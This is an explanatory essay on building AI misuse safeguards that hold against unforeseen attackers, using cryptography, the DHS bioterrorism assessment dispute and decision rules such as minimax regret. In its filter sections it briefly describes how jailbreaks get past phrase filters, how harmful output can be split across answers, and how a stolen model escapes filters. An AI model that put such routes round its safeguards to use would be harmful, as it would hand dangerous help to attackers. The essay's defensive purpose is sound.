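# Designing AI misuse safeguards without predicting the attacker's strategy

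## What does it mean for a safeguard not to depend on the attacker's strategy?

A misuse safeguard is any measure that stops or limits people using an AI system to cause harm. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use several at once. They train the model to refuse certain requests, filter what users type and what the model answers, restrict access to the most capable versions, and monitor accounts for signs of abuse. Attackers choose their method once these measures are in place, often after testing them, so a safeguard designed around the methods its builders expected can fail against the first one they did not expect. To avoid this, designers of strategy-independent safeguards aim for protection that holds against every method an attacker might choose, within a stated limit on what the attacker can do.

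A chatbot might have two filters to keep it from giving out instructions for a nerve agent. The phrase filter blocks requests that resemble trick phrasings that have worked before. The content filter checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks any text that contains usable instructions, however the user asked for them. An attacker who invents a new disguise for his request gets past the phrase filter, but he gets past the content filter only if the disguise also changes the answer so much that the filter no longer recognises the instructions.

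Most real filters are models, and their training examples take the place of a literal list of phrases. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), which compares the side effects of such defences, notes that defenders often assume they have a curated dataset of prompts labelled safe or adversarial. Such a dataset is in effect a forecast of attacks, even if nobody wrote down a probability. According to *DoubtProbe* (2026), a filter trained on collected attacks can become less reliable when someone rewords or reframes a request, because the filter has to interpret the request and the attacker is trying to manipulate that interpretation. A content filter needs training examples too, so it also relies on a forecast, but only of what dangerous answers look like, which is narrower than all the ways of asking for them. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are filters built from written rules about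 permitted and forbidden content, are one attempt at this narrower forecast.

Some of the terms here come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts. Misuse, which the report's glossary calls "malicious use", means intentionally using an AI system to cause harm. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes a model give help its safeguards should block. Red teaming is an authorised attempt to break a safeguard in order to measure or improve it. The glossary defines "open-ended domains" as settings with so many possible scenarios that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use. A general-purpose chatbot works in such a setting, so red teamers should not expect to find every jailbreak.

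### Goal, capability and strategy

A threat model is the defender's stated assumptions about an attacker's goal, capability and strategy. The goal is what the attacker wants to achieve. Capability covers the queries the attacker can send, the money they can spend, the parts of the system they can reach and what they know about the defence. Strategy is the particular method and sequence of actions they choose from everything their capability allows.

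*MobileJailBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate a phone, has a threat model that restricts which channels the attacker can use but does not prescribe what he writes in them. The attacker is a malicious user who wants the agent to carry out harmful or unlawful actions. He may write instructions to the agent and plant material in designated places such as the clipboard. He may not alter the simulated phone's state directly, call privileged functions, or tamper with the system instructions, the model's parameters or the test software.

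A capability bound limits what the attacker is assumed to be able to do, without assuming how he will use those abilities. Defenders have a practical reason to prefer such bounds to guesses about strategy. They can't control how an attacker words his queries, but they can often check a capability bound and sometimes enforce it, for example by capping the number of queries per account or by keeping the model on their own servers.

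Common usage of the term "threat modelling" blurs the distinction. Bengio and colleagues define it as a process of finding vulnerabilities and anticipating how someone could exploit them, and a team that follows this definition may well produce a list of expected methods. Such a list is useful for finding vulnerabilities but is a poor basis for claiming that there are none.

### How cryptography drew the line

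Cryptographers have argued about this for much longer than AI developers. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, set out six requirements for an army's cipher system. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, was that the system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. This applied to the tables, code dictionaries and mechanical devices, but not to the key, the short piece of information that correspondents share and can change. Kerckhoffs argued that if many officers carry a system that has to stay secret, every engagement involving one of them could expose it. The requirement was contested at the time; Kerckhoffs reports general agreement only on the last three of his six.

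Modern textbooks add that a short key is easier to guard than a whole algorithm, and easier to replace after a leak. In *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) argues that each secret in any security system is a potential point of failure, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace. The phrase filter does badly by this standard, because its protection depends on attackers not knowing which phrasings it catches, and they can find that out by trying different phrasings.

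In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon turned the principle into a mathematical assumption that the enemy knows the system being used. He acknowledged that real codebreakers often do not know it, but argued that the assumption restricts the theory less than it seems to, because a codebreaker who is unsure which of three ciphers he faces can treat the choice of cipher as part of the key. He also considered the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run, since a designer must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually. Shannon compared this with game theory, where analysts assume that the opponent finds out one's strategy.

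The assumption covers what the attacker knows, but not what he will do with that knowledge. The standard position is to assume nothing about what he will do. Katz and Lindell write in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* that every security definition has the same general form: a scheme is secure if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". They stress that the definition "never assumes anything about the adversary's strategy", and call this the arbitrary adversary principle.

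The "specified power" can be quite detailed. For encryption, the weakest attacker in the textbook sees only scrambled messages. A stronger one also has some pairs of original and scrambled text, an even stronger one can have texts of their choice encrypted, and the strongest can also have messages of their choice decrypted. A definition names one of these levels and adds a limit on computation, such as decades of work on a supercomputer. The definition must then cover everything an attacker with that power could try, including methods nobody has thought of yet.

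Goldreich (2019) points out in *On the Foundations of Cryptography* that the adversary acts after the designer has finished and will look for attacks the designer did not envision. Countermeasures against specific attacks are therefore not enough, and Goldreich thinks a designer can justify assumptions only about the adversary's computational abilities. The Vigenère cipher, for example, dates from the sixteenth century, and many people thought it was unbreakable. Katz and Lindell note that a systematic attack took hundreds of years to appear. The cipher's resistance to known methods until then was little evidence that it was secure.

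AI safeguard research often assumes weaker attackers. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) presents a defence that rewrites prompts before they reach the model. The paper distinguishes an attacker who does not know a defence exists from one who knows that some prompt-level defence is active but not the specific rule. The second attacker is roughly the one Kerckhoffs had in mind, if the rule counts as the key, although Kerckhoffs's enemy would also know the full design. The experiments use fixed attacks, so, as the paper acknowledges, they test the defence only against an attacker who is unaware of it. They do not test adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence.

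### Two ways to choose a safeguard

The difference between forecasting attacks and bounding them fits into two formulas. Let L(s, a) be the loss when an attacker uses attack a against safeguard s. The loss includes the harm done, and it can also include what the safeguard costs legitimate users through false refusals, meaning legitimate requests that it blocks. A defender with a forecast gives each attack a probability p(a) and picks the safeguard with the smallest expected loss:

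choose s to minimise Σ p(a) · L(s, a), summed over all attacks a

A defender without a forecast names a set A of attacks that he cannot rule out, often called an uncertainty set, and picks the safeguard whose worst result is least bad:

choose s to minimise the maximum of L(s, a) over all attacks a in A

The second rule has the name minimax loss. It fits Shannon's assumption closely, since an attacker who has studied s and wants to do as much damage as possible will pick the attack that gives the maximum. (Other rules also manage without a single forecast; minimax regret, for instance, compares each option with the best choice in hindsight.)

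The two formulas can give very different results, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the phrase filter almost always stops familiar phrasings and almost never stops new ones, while the content filter works equally well against both but wrongly refuses more legitimate requests. The defender predicts that 95% of attacks will use familiar phrasings.

| | Loss, familiar phrasing | Loss, new phrasing | Expected loss under the forecast | Largest loss |
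|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase filter | 1 | 90 | 5.45 | 90 |
| Content filter | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The phrase filter is the better choice if the forecast is right, but the content filter has the lower worst-case loss. The content filter also becomes the better choice under the forecast once new phrasings make up more than about 10% of attacks. Attackers control that share, and installing the phrase filter gives them a reason to raise it.

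### What the worst-case formula still assumes

Minimax loss doesn't require p(a), but the defender still has to supply A, a definition of harm and a list of what to protect. Every safeguard rests on assumptions, and any of these three can be wrong.

The guarantee depends on which attacks A includes. An attacker might steal a copy of the model and run it on his own computers, where neither filter operates, causing a loss of 100. If A includes this theft, both filters have the same maximum loss and the formula ranks them equally. If A excludes it, the content filter has the smaller maximum loss, but its guarantee doesn't cover theft. *AlcaTRAz*, for example, excludes attacks that bypass the prompt, such as further training of the model. If a security definition leaves out an attack that is possible in practice, a system can be broken despite a valid proof. Katz and Lindell recount that engineers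 put encryption schemes with valid security proofs on smart cards, and an attacker could then work out the key by monitoring the card's power consumption, which the definition had not allowed for. They argue that stating a definition at least lets people see what went wrong.

For language models, A is especially hard to write down because any text might be an attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, contrast language models with image classifiers, where researchers could study an attacker who changes each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. That bound was artificial, and the problem remains largely unsolved even with it, but everyone could agree on what counted as an attack.

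Harm is just as hard to define, even in cryptography. Defining "secure" to mean that nobody can recover the key would allow a scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted. If the definition instead requires that nobody can recover the whole message, a scheme could still reveal 90% of a salary database. Rando and colleagues argue that a formal loss function cannot express safety for language models, because harm depends on context and is partly subjective. In one of their examples, a user types out a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The output is harmful by a literal definition, but the user has learned nothing. A definition based on uplift would handle this case better, because uplift is how much the system raises a person's chance of causing a given harm compared with other available means. However, uplift is harder to measure.

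They also report that some researchers are more hopeful. An image classifier has to label every picture correctly, whereas a jailbreak defence only has to prevent certain behaviour, whatever the context, so jailbreak defence might be the simpler problem. This is the general form of the argument for the content filter. It is more convincing for a narrow target like nerve agent instructions than for "harm to others", and even for narrow targets, Rando and colleagues observe that non-experts find it hard to judge whether weapon instructions would work.

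Defenders also need to state what they are protecting. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for safeguards that specifies the attacks, the harm and the scope. The attacks are known or readily discoverable instances of certain jailbreak methods, and the harm is that the model reliably gives operational help. The scope is cybersecurity and mass-casualty threats from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. FAR.AI says that meeting the standard does not guarantee a secure model, since it omits some jailbreak methods and some domains of harm. The standard is therefore closer to a good list of attacks than to the cryptographers' "any adversary", but its limits are clear to a reader.

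### Four ways to rely less on forecasts

Designers have several ways to depend less on predicting attacks, and they promise different things:

- Guaranteeing protection over a whole class of attacks promises that no attack in the class will succeed, or that none will succeed more often than a stated rate.
- Choosing well over many attacker models promises an acceptable result whichever of the models turns out to be right, without a guarantee that any particular attack will fail.
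- Guarding a necessary step, something every successful misuse must pass through whatever the strategy, promises that an attacker who changes his method will still meet the safeguard.
- Detecting and repairing quickly promises that an unforeseen attack, once it has worked, will not go on working for long.

The content filter belongs to the third approach, and it covers every strategy only if every attacker must take the step it guards. Anyone who wants this chatbot's help with a nerve agent must at some point get the content out of it. But an attacker can spread that content over several answers or get it in a form the filter doesn't recognise, and someone with a stolen copy of the model can run it without the filter. A designer who says that every attacker must pass through the filter is making a claim about what attackers can do, and has to defend it like any other capability bound.

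## Why do forecasts of attacks mislead defenders?

Governments were forecasting attacks long before AI companies were, and one well-documented dispute over their forecasts concerns bioterrorism. In 2004 a US presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years, so that officials could decide how to spend biodefence money. DHS completed its first assessment in 2006 and asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. In its 2008 review, the council recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

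### A probability for every choice

DHS's analysts assessed 28 biological agents using probabilistic risk assessment, a method that originated in the study of nuclear reactor accidents. They drew an event tree, a diagram in which each stage of an attack branches into possible outcomes and each branch has a probability. *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, a chapter of the National Academies' review, lists 17 stages. Five depended on whether the authorities intercepted or detected the attack, and the other twelve were choices by the terrorist, such as which agent to use or what type of target to attack. The analysts asked experts for the probabilities at both kinds of stage, so the tree represented a terrorist's choice of target in the same way as a reactor valve that might fail. They then multiplied the probabilities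 along each path, combined the results with estimates of deaths, and ranked the agents by expected fatalities.

The review committee objected that terrorists watch the defences and choose whatever attack serves their goals, so the probability that they choose a given attack should be "an output of analysis, not an input". The probabilities in the tree were also based on past events, but terrorists look ahead and adapt their tactics to any weakness they can see.

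*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), written by five members of the committee, uses the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an illustration. Experts would have given small probabilities to Al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to it choosing planes as the weapon. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have produced a very small number, and analysts would have dismissed the risk. But any scenario described in enough detail has a small probability, and an event tree is supposed to add up a great many such scenarios. The committee's main objection, that the probabilities stay the same when the defences change, is more convincing.

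### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Analysts often summarise terrorism risk in a short formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability that someone attempts the attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. If, for example, the threat is 10%, the vulnerability is 50% and the consequence is 1,000 deaths, the expected loss is 50 lives. Halving the vulnerability then appears to save 25 lives.

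That calculation works for earthquakes, because reinforcing a building doesn't change the chance of an earthquake. A terrorist who notices the reinforcement may attack a different building. The reinforcement then lowers the threat to one building and raises it for another, so the estimate of 25 lives saved could be too low for the first building and too high for the city. An analyst who uses the formula to choose defences has to know how each one would change the threat, which the formula doesn't include.

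### Four ways an attacker can upset a forecast

Gerald Brown, who sat on the committee, extended the argument with the risk analyst Tony Cox. Their 2011 paper, *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, uses invented examples to show how a forecast by well-trained, unbiased experts can still be badly wrong.

**A forecast of attacks becomes wrong when the attacker responds to it.** Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker knows the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work, so he carries out the third. Whatever order the experts choose, the two attacks they rank as most likely will have a probability of zero.

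**The forecast fulfils itself.** A different attacker has little idea what will work, so he attempts whichever attack the defender's analysis rates most likely to succeed. The top-ranked attack then happens because it was ranked first, so a random ranking would have been just as accurate. The same expert estimates could appear in both examples, so defenders can't tell from the estimates alone which attack is the real danger, because that depends on how the attacker chooses.

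Both examples require the attacker to learn the results of the analysis. DHS originally classified its 2006 report as secret, which made that harder. However, an attacker can infer a good deal from the defences, since defenders tend to put the most protection where they expect attacks or have the most to lose. AI safeguards are easier to study than most, because anyone with an account can send requests and see which ones the system blocks.

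The chance that an attack would succeed may vary from day to day, and an attacker can wait until it is high enough. Suppose every value between 0 and 100% is equally likely each day. An attacker who strikes on the first day succeeds half the time, while one who waits for a chance of at least 90% waits ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time. Vulnerability in the formula is the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, so it depends on the attacker's patience as well as on the target. Someone who wants to misuse a chatbot can also wait, for instance until a company releases a new model whose safeguards have had little testing.

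A forecast can mislead a defender even when it stays secret and the data are accurate, because the attacker knows something the defender doesn't. Brown and Cox imagine a defender with records of more than 2,000 past attacks of two types, A and B. Some attackers were elite and others ordinary, but the defender doesn't know this and sees only the totals.

| | Successful type A attacks | Successful type B attacks |
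|---|---|---|
| All attackers (what the defender sees) | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

The defender concludes that type A attacks are about four times as likely to succeed and strengthens the defences against them. But type B is easier for both groups, and looks harder in the totals only because ordinary attackers carried out nearly all the type B attacks. Once type A becomes less attractive, attackers switch to type B, and each group's success rate roughly doubles. If all of them switched and kept the success rates in the table, the overall rate would rise from 29% to about 49%, instead of falling to the roughly 11% the defender expected.

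The elite group's 91% rests on only eleven attacks, so a careful analyst wouldn't give it much weight in real data. The example shows that this kind of mistake is possible, but not how common it is. Brown and Cox's two-target example has the same limit. In it, an attacker's research into his options before choosing can make it better to spread the defences than to concentrate them on the likelier target.

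As evidence that experts forecast badly in practice, they cite Philip Tetlock's research on political judgement and report that expert probabilities for the actions of other nations, combatants and leaders tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. That research covers political forecasting in general, so it gives a reason to distrust estimates of terrorists' choices, but it did not test the estimates in the DHS assessment.

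### The case for expert probabilities

Brown and Cox were answering *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), by Ezell, Bennett and colleagues. In passages that Brown and Cox quote, Ezell and colleagues call expected consequences a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk. They also argue that every probability, for terrorism as for natural hazards, is conditional on what the analyst currently knows. Steven Bennett had managed the assessment at DHS, so people involved in the original dispute were still arguing on both sides.

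DHS (2008) defended the assessment in more detail in its reply to a draft of the review, denying that it had ignored terrorists' intelligence. DHS said the experts had discussed terrorists' objectives and how they make decisions before giving probabilities, and that intelligence analysts had real, if incomplete, information about what terrorists do. Stephen Pollock, a committee member, had defended this possibility at a 2007 meeting. DHS also consulted outside experts, and concluded from their answers and the literature that assigning probabilities to terrorists' decisions was at worst scientifically debatable. It said a simpler analysis, run in parallel, had confirmed 75% to 80% of the main analysis's priorities.

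An expert who knows that a group wants publicity and has no laboratory can build both facts into a probability, which answers the charge that the experts treated terrorists as mindless. But a probability given in 2006 applies to terrorists who face the defences of 2006. To predict what will happen after the government stockpiles a vaccine, an official has to ask the experts again with the stockpile in mind, and repeat this for every option. The two analyses agree, but neither was compared with how terrorists respond to a new defence, so their agreement doesn't show that either can predict that response.

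Expert probabilities may be good enough for a rough ranking of present dangers. But DHS also wanted the ranking to guide investment, and investment changes the defences that terrorists see.

### Treating the attack as a decision

The review proposed a middle course, which keeps probabilities for events that nobody chooses and drops them for events that somebody does. Parnell and colleagues describe three versions:

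- In a decision model, the terrorist's actions and the government's strategy are decisions. Whether the terrorist manages to obtain an agent, and how much harm it does, remain uncertain events with probabilities.
- In a three-level model, the defender invests first, the attacker sees the investments and responds, and the defender then uses what it has bought to limit the damage.
- In a game-theoretic model, the analyst also varies the consequences at random, to capture the range of possible outcomes.

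In each case, the analyst enters the attacker's objectives and options, and the model calculates which option best serves those objectives. Adding a defence can change the attacker's best option, so the model accounts for attackers who avoid well-defended targets.

DHS objected that these models make terrorists too clever. A model in which the attacker always picks the most damaging option assumes that he knows which option that is, and DHS pointed out that even the US government, after years of building consequence models, could not always predict this for biological weapons. An accurate model would need the consequences as the terrorist imagines them, and DHS had no such data. (Adversarial risk analysis, a related method, at least drops the assumption that the two sides share the same knowledge, as *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* notes.)

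The objection is a reason to doubt these models as predictions of what terrorists will do. It matters less if the defender only wants an upper limit on the damage, because a confused attacker can't be expected to do more harm than a well-informed one who has the same options and is trying to do as much as possible. But a defender who plans for the well-informed attacker may spend money on attacks that no real group would manage.

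### Attacks missing from the training data

Machine learning researchers ran into a similar problem with image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it in ways that people barely notice or that don't stop them from recognising what it shows. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers alter training pictures as an attacker would and teach the classifier to label them correctly. Most researchers tested the classifier against the same kind of attack they had used in training.

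In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, to test how well image classifiers resist attacks they weren't trained against. They trained 48 classifiers, each against one of eight attacks, at various strengths. Developers commonly used two of these attacks, one that limits how much each pixel may change and one that limits the total change across the picture. The researchers used the other six to test defences built against the common two. These six included warping the picture and covering parts of it with artificial fog or snow, and the researchers tuned each distortion to best fool the particular classifier.

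For each attack, the researchers compared a classifier's accuracy with the best accuracy they could get by training against that attack. A score of 100 means the classifier did as well as if its developers had foreseen the attack. Undefended classifiers averaged 14.0 over the six test attacks. Training with the limit on total change raised this average to at most 50.7. Training against both common attacks at once took twice as much computing and reached only 50.9.

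Training harder against the expected attack could also make a classifier worse against other attacks. When the researchers raised the largest pixel change used in training from 4 to 16, the score against the expected attack rose from 72.1 to 89.1. But the average score against the six test attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5, a drop that a developer testing only against the expected attack would have missed.

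The classifier that scored 50.7 was also less accurate on unaltered pictures, labelling 76.8% of them correctly, compared with 86.7% for the undefended one. ImageNet-UA is itself limited to a list of six test attacks, and Kang and colleagues do not claim that a good score protects against every conceivable attack.

Defenders of language models face the same difficulty. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that published defences which had stopped nearly all attacks in their original tests usually failed against attacks adapted to each defence. Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that getting harmful outputs from AI models has become harder but that users can still sometimes do it. This is progress, but an attacker needs only one attack that works, so worst-case robustness depends on the best attack that remains.

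### Wrong probabilities and missing attacks

These cases show that a defender can give the wrong probability to an attack he knows about or leave an attack off his list. Brown and Cox's four examples all involve wrong probabilities, because the analyst had listed every attack that took place. ImageNet-UA involves missing attacks, since a classifier trained only on pixel changes has not been trained on artificial fog.

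An attack missing from the defender's list needs a different remedy from a listed attack of unknown probability, even though one could describe the omission as assigning a probability of zero. A defender who has listed an attack can estimate the damage it would do even if he has no idea how likely it is. He can then apply minimax loss to the range of probabilities he can't rule out, as Brown and Cox recommend. He can also model the attacker's choice as a decision, as the committee proposed. Neither remedy helps with a missing attack. If the analyst leaves a pathogen out of the model, the simulated terrorist can't choose it, and no worst-case calculation will include it.

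Defenders can add missing attacks to their list sooner if they search for them. The committee suggested a template for quickly assessing newly recognised pathogens, and red teaming does something similar for AI systems, since testers add each jailbreak they find to the list. Both depend on somebody noticing the new threat, preferably before an attacker uses it.

Defenders need measures that don't depend on a list of attack methods if they are to be protected against attacks nobody has noticed. They can limit what attackers are able to do, or guard a step that every attacker has to take. Brown and Cox favour resilience, the ability of a system to keep working or recover quickly after damage. They describe how US military analysts study infrastructure by asking how its operators would respond to severe disruption, including the worst attacks an adversary could carry out. A backup power line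 helps whether a bomb, a storm or an unforeseen method of sabotage cuts the main one, provided that the same event doesn't cut both.

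## How can a defender choose when attack probabilities are unknown?

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing a defence when the defender knows the possible attacks but not their probabilities. Each rule requires the defender to supply something other than probabilities, and two rules can lead to different choices given the same facts. Brown and Cox, who criticised the DHS bioterrorism assessment, invented an example small enough to work through by hand.

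### Two targets and three kinds of attacker

Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who can make only one attack, on one of two targets, say port cities A and B. Both sides know that an attack on A has a 30% chance of succeeding and an attack on B has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended city kills one million people. The defender can spend his whole budget on one city, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or split it, which cuts the deaths in either city to 200,000. Neither option changes an attack's chance of success. The attacker cares only about succeeding, so he chooses B.

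On these facts he will attack B, and the defender should protect B. But the attacker may do some research before he strikes, and the defender doesn't know how much it will tell him. Brown and Cox consider three possibilities:

- An uninformed attacker learns nothing that would change his choice. He might discover that the chance of success at B is really 40% or 80%, and at A 25% or 35%, but B is still the better bet in every combination.
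- A half-informed attacker can find out for certain whether an attack on B would work, but learns nothing about A. There is a 60% chance that he gets good news and attacks B. Otherwise he tries A, with a 30% chance of success.
- A fully informed attacker finds out about both. He attacks A if it would work (30%), attacks B if only B would work (70% × 60% = 42%), and calls off the attack if neither would.

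The expected number of deaths follows from these chances. For example, if the defender protects B and the attacker is half-informed, attacks on B contribute 0.6 × 100,000 = 60,000 expected deaths and attacks on A contribute 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 120,000, for a total of 180,000.

| Expected deaths | Uninformed attacker | Half-informed attacker | Fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend A heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
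| Defend B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split the budget | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox give a full calculation only for the half-informed case, where defending B saves 540,000 lives and splitting saves 576,000. Those figures agree with the table, because 720,000 people would be expected to die with no defence. Defending A is the worst choice against every attacker, so any sensible rule rejects it, leaving a choice between defending B and splitting.

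A successful attack is more likely when the attacker is fully informed (72%) than when he is uninformed (60%), although Brown and Cox also say that the defender's risk is lowest when he is fully informed because he then sometimes doesn't attack. Full information reduces the chance of an attack from 100% to 72%, but every attack he launches succeeds.

### Expected loss, minimax loss and minimax regret

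The earlier formulas for expected loss and minimax loss apply here, with attacker types in place of individual attacks. Let L(s, c) be the expected loss if the defender chooses defence s and the attacker is of type c. A defender who minimises expected loss and thinks the three types equally likely expects 194,000 deaths from defending B and 136,000 from splitting, so he splits. People who have no idea of the probabilities often assume they are equal. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim (2010) argues that this is a mistake, because a uniform distribution is itself a claim about the world, and someone who knows only what is possible knows too little to make it.

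The minimax loss rule picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss over C, the set of attacker types that the defender can't rule out. If C contains all three types, the worst result is 342,000 deaths for defending B and 144,000 for splitting, so the defender splits. In Brown and Cox's version, the set contains probability distributions over what the attacker knows instead of single types. If it contains every distribution over the three types, the defender still splits, because an average of losses can't be larger than the largest of them.

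Minimax regret compares each defence with the one the defender would have chosen if he had known the attacker's type:

regret(s, c) = L(s, c) − the smallest loss that any available defence gives against c

choose s to minimise the maximum of regret(s, c) over all types c in C

| Regret (deaths) | Uninformed attacker | Half-informed attacker | Fully informed attacker | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
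| Defend A heavily | 540,000 | 468,000 | 306,000 | 540,000 |
| Defend B heavily | 0 | 36,000 | 198,000 | 198,000 |
| Split the budget | 60,000 | 0 | 0 | 60,000 |

Splitting is again the best choice. Its largest regret, 60,000 lives, is also the most that a defender who splits could save by finding out what the attacker knows, so it limits how much that intelligence is worth to him.

The two rules can rank safeguards differently when some attack is equally bad whatever the defender does. In the earlier example of a phrase filter and a content filter, stealing the model caused a loss of 100 under either filter, so minimax loss ranked them equally. Minimax regret ranks the content filter higher, because the regret from theft is zero for both filters and the largest regret from other attacks is 9 for the content filter and 80 for the phrase filter.

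But a regret of zero only means that no available option would have done better. Popper (2022) points out in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* that every option may still lead to a bad result. For example, if a company chooses the content filter by this rule, that choice does nothing to prevent theft.

### Which attackers belong in the set?

If the defender decides that no attacker could be fully informed and drops that type from the set, minimax regret switches from splitting to defending B, because the largest regret from defending B falls from 198,000 to 36,000 while that from splitting stays at 60,000. Minimax loss still favours splitting, which has a largest loss of 144,000, compared with 180,000 for defending B.

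The defender can work out how confident he would need to be. If the attacker must be either uninformed or fully informed, defending B saves 60,000 lives compared with splitting when he is uninformed, and costs 198,000 when he is fully informed. With a probability p that he is uninformed, defending B is better only if

60,000p > 198,000(1 − p), which means p > 198/258, or about 77%

If the alternative to an uninformed attacker is a half-informed one, the threshold drops to 37.5%. In either case, the defender only needs to judge whether the probability is above or below the threshold, not estimate it exactly. Many people who couldn't defend an estimate of 60% could say with some confidence that the probability is below 77%. Anyone with an account can test a public chatbot's safeguards, so a fully informed attacker is hard to dismiss.

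Critics object that worst-case rules make defenders sacrifice too much to protect against remote dangers, and the example supports them. Suppose the defender has good reason to think there is a 95% chance that the attacker is uninformed and a 5% chance that the attacker is fully informed. Defending B then leads to about 74,000 expected deaths, while splitting leads to about 121,000. A defender who ignores these probabilities and applies minimax loss to all three types will split, accepting about 47,000 more expected deaths to guard against an attacker who probably doesn't exist.

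Brown and Cox's version of the rule can avoid this overspending because its uncertainty set contains probability distributions. A defender who is sure that the chance of an informed attacker is at most 5% can leave out every distribution that makes it higher. The worst remaining case is then 74,000 deaths for defending B and 121,000 for splitting, so minimax loss favours defending B. If he is sure enough to leave only one distribution in the set, the rule becomes ordinary expected loss. Overspending therefore comes from a set that is wider than the evidence requires. This reply is sound, but the defender has to justify the 5%, and his evidence for it may be no better than the expert estimates he wanted to avoid.

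The other common objection is that choosing the uncertainty set still requires judgement. The three attacker types differ in what they know, but all care only about success. Bier and Cox (2017), in *Coping with Uncertainty in Adversarial Risk Analysis*, note that experts may disagree about whether terrorists care more about deaths or economic damage, and that the answer may vary between groups and over time. They use the term "deep uncertainty" for the question of whether terrorists look for the best attack or settle for one that is good enough.

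Changing the attacker's goal affects the defender's choice in the two-city example. Suppose an attacker does no research but can see the defences and wants to kill as many people as possible. If the defender protects B, this attacker expects to kill 60,000 people at B or 300,000 at A, so he attacks A. If the defender splits the defences, the attacker chooses B and expects to kill 120,000. If this attacker replaces the fully informed one in the set, the largest regret from defending B rises to 180,000, and splitting is again the better choice under both rules. The defender who dropped the fully informed attacker gave an argument about research, but his choice also depended on an assumption about motives that he may not have noticed.

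Minimax regret also depends on which defences are considered. When the set contains only the uninformed and half-informed attackers, the rule favours defending B. Suppose a new plan would limit deaths to 50,000 against the half-informed attacker but allow 600,000 against the uninformed one. A defender following the rule wouldn't choose this plan, because its largest regret is 540,000. But it would become the best defence against the half-informed attacker, which would raise the largest regret to 130,000 for defending B and 94,000 for splitting. The rule would then favour splitting, although neither of those defences had changed. Minimax loss doesn't have this problem, because it compares each defence's own losses.

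Supporters of these rules can fairly reply that the judgement they require is coarser than a probability and easier to check. Whether an attacker could test a target in advance, for example, depends partly on access and equipment, which other people can examine and dispute. An estimate that a terrorist will make a particular choice with probability 0.14 gives them much less to examine. Even so, somebody has to decide what the set includes, and the conclusion can depend on that decision.

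### Info-gap: how wrong can the best guess be?

Ben-Haim's info-gap theory is for a defender who doesn't know where to draw that boundary. He supplies a best guess and the worst outcome he is prepared to accept, then asks how wrong the guess could be before a given defence would produce something worse. Ben-Haim calls the rule robust satisficing, using the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough. With losses, it has this form:

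robustness(s) = the largest α for which L(s, u) ≤ Lc for every u in U(α)

choose s to maximise robustness(s)

u is whatever the defender is unsure about, and Lc is the largest loss they will tolerate. U(α) is the set of possibilities within a distance α of the best guess, so it grows as α does. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Robust-Satisficing Behavior*, contrasts this with optimising, which means choosing whatever would be best if the guess were right. The same lecture notes include a robustness analysis of a real intelligence question, whether Osama bin Laden was at Abbottabad.

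In the two-city example, suppose the defender's best guess is that the attacker is uninformed, and let α be the largest probability that he is half-informed or fully informed instead. The worst expected loss is then 60,000 + 282,000α deaths for defending B and 120,000 + 24,000α for splitting. Defending B does better if the guess is right, but its worst expected loss rises much faster as α increases. Which defence is more robust depends on how many deaths the defender will tolerate.

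| Largest tolerable loss (expected deaths) | Robustness of defending B | Robustness of splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 14% | Exceeds the limit even if the guess is right |
| 120,000 | 21% | 0% |
| 130,000 | 25% | 42% |
| 140,000 | 28% | 83% |
| 150,000 | 32% | 100% |

The better choice changes when the defender's limit is about 126,000 deaths. At that limit, both defences can tolerate a 23% chance that the guess is wrong, which is equivalent to the earlier 77% threshold. A defender with a lower limit should protect B, and one with a higher limit should split. The stricter defender therefore takes the larger gamble, because only the riskier defence can meet the lower limit.

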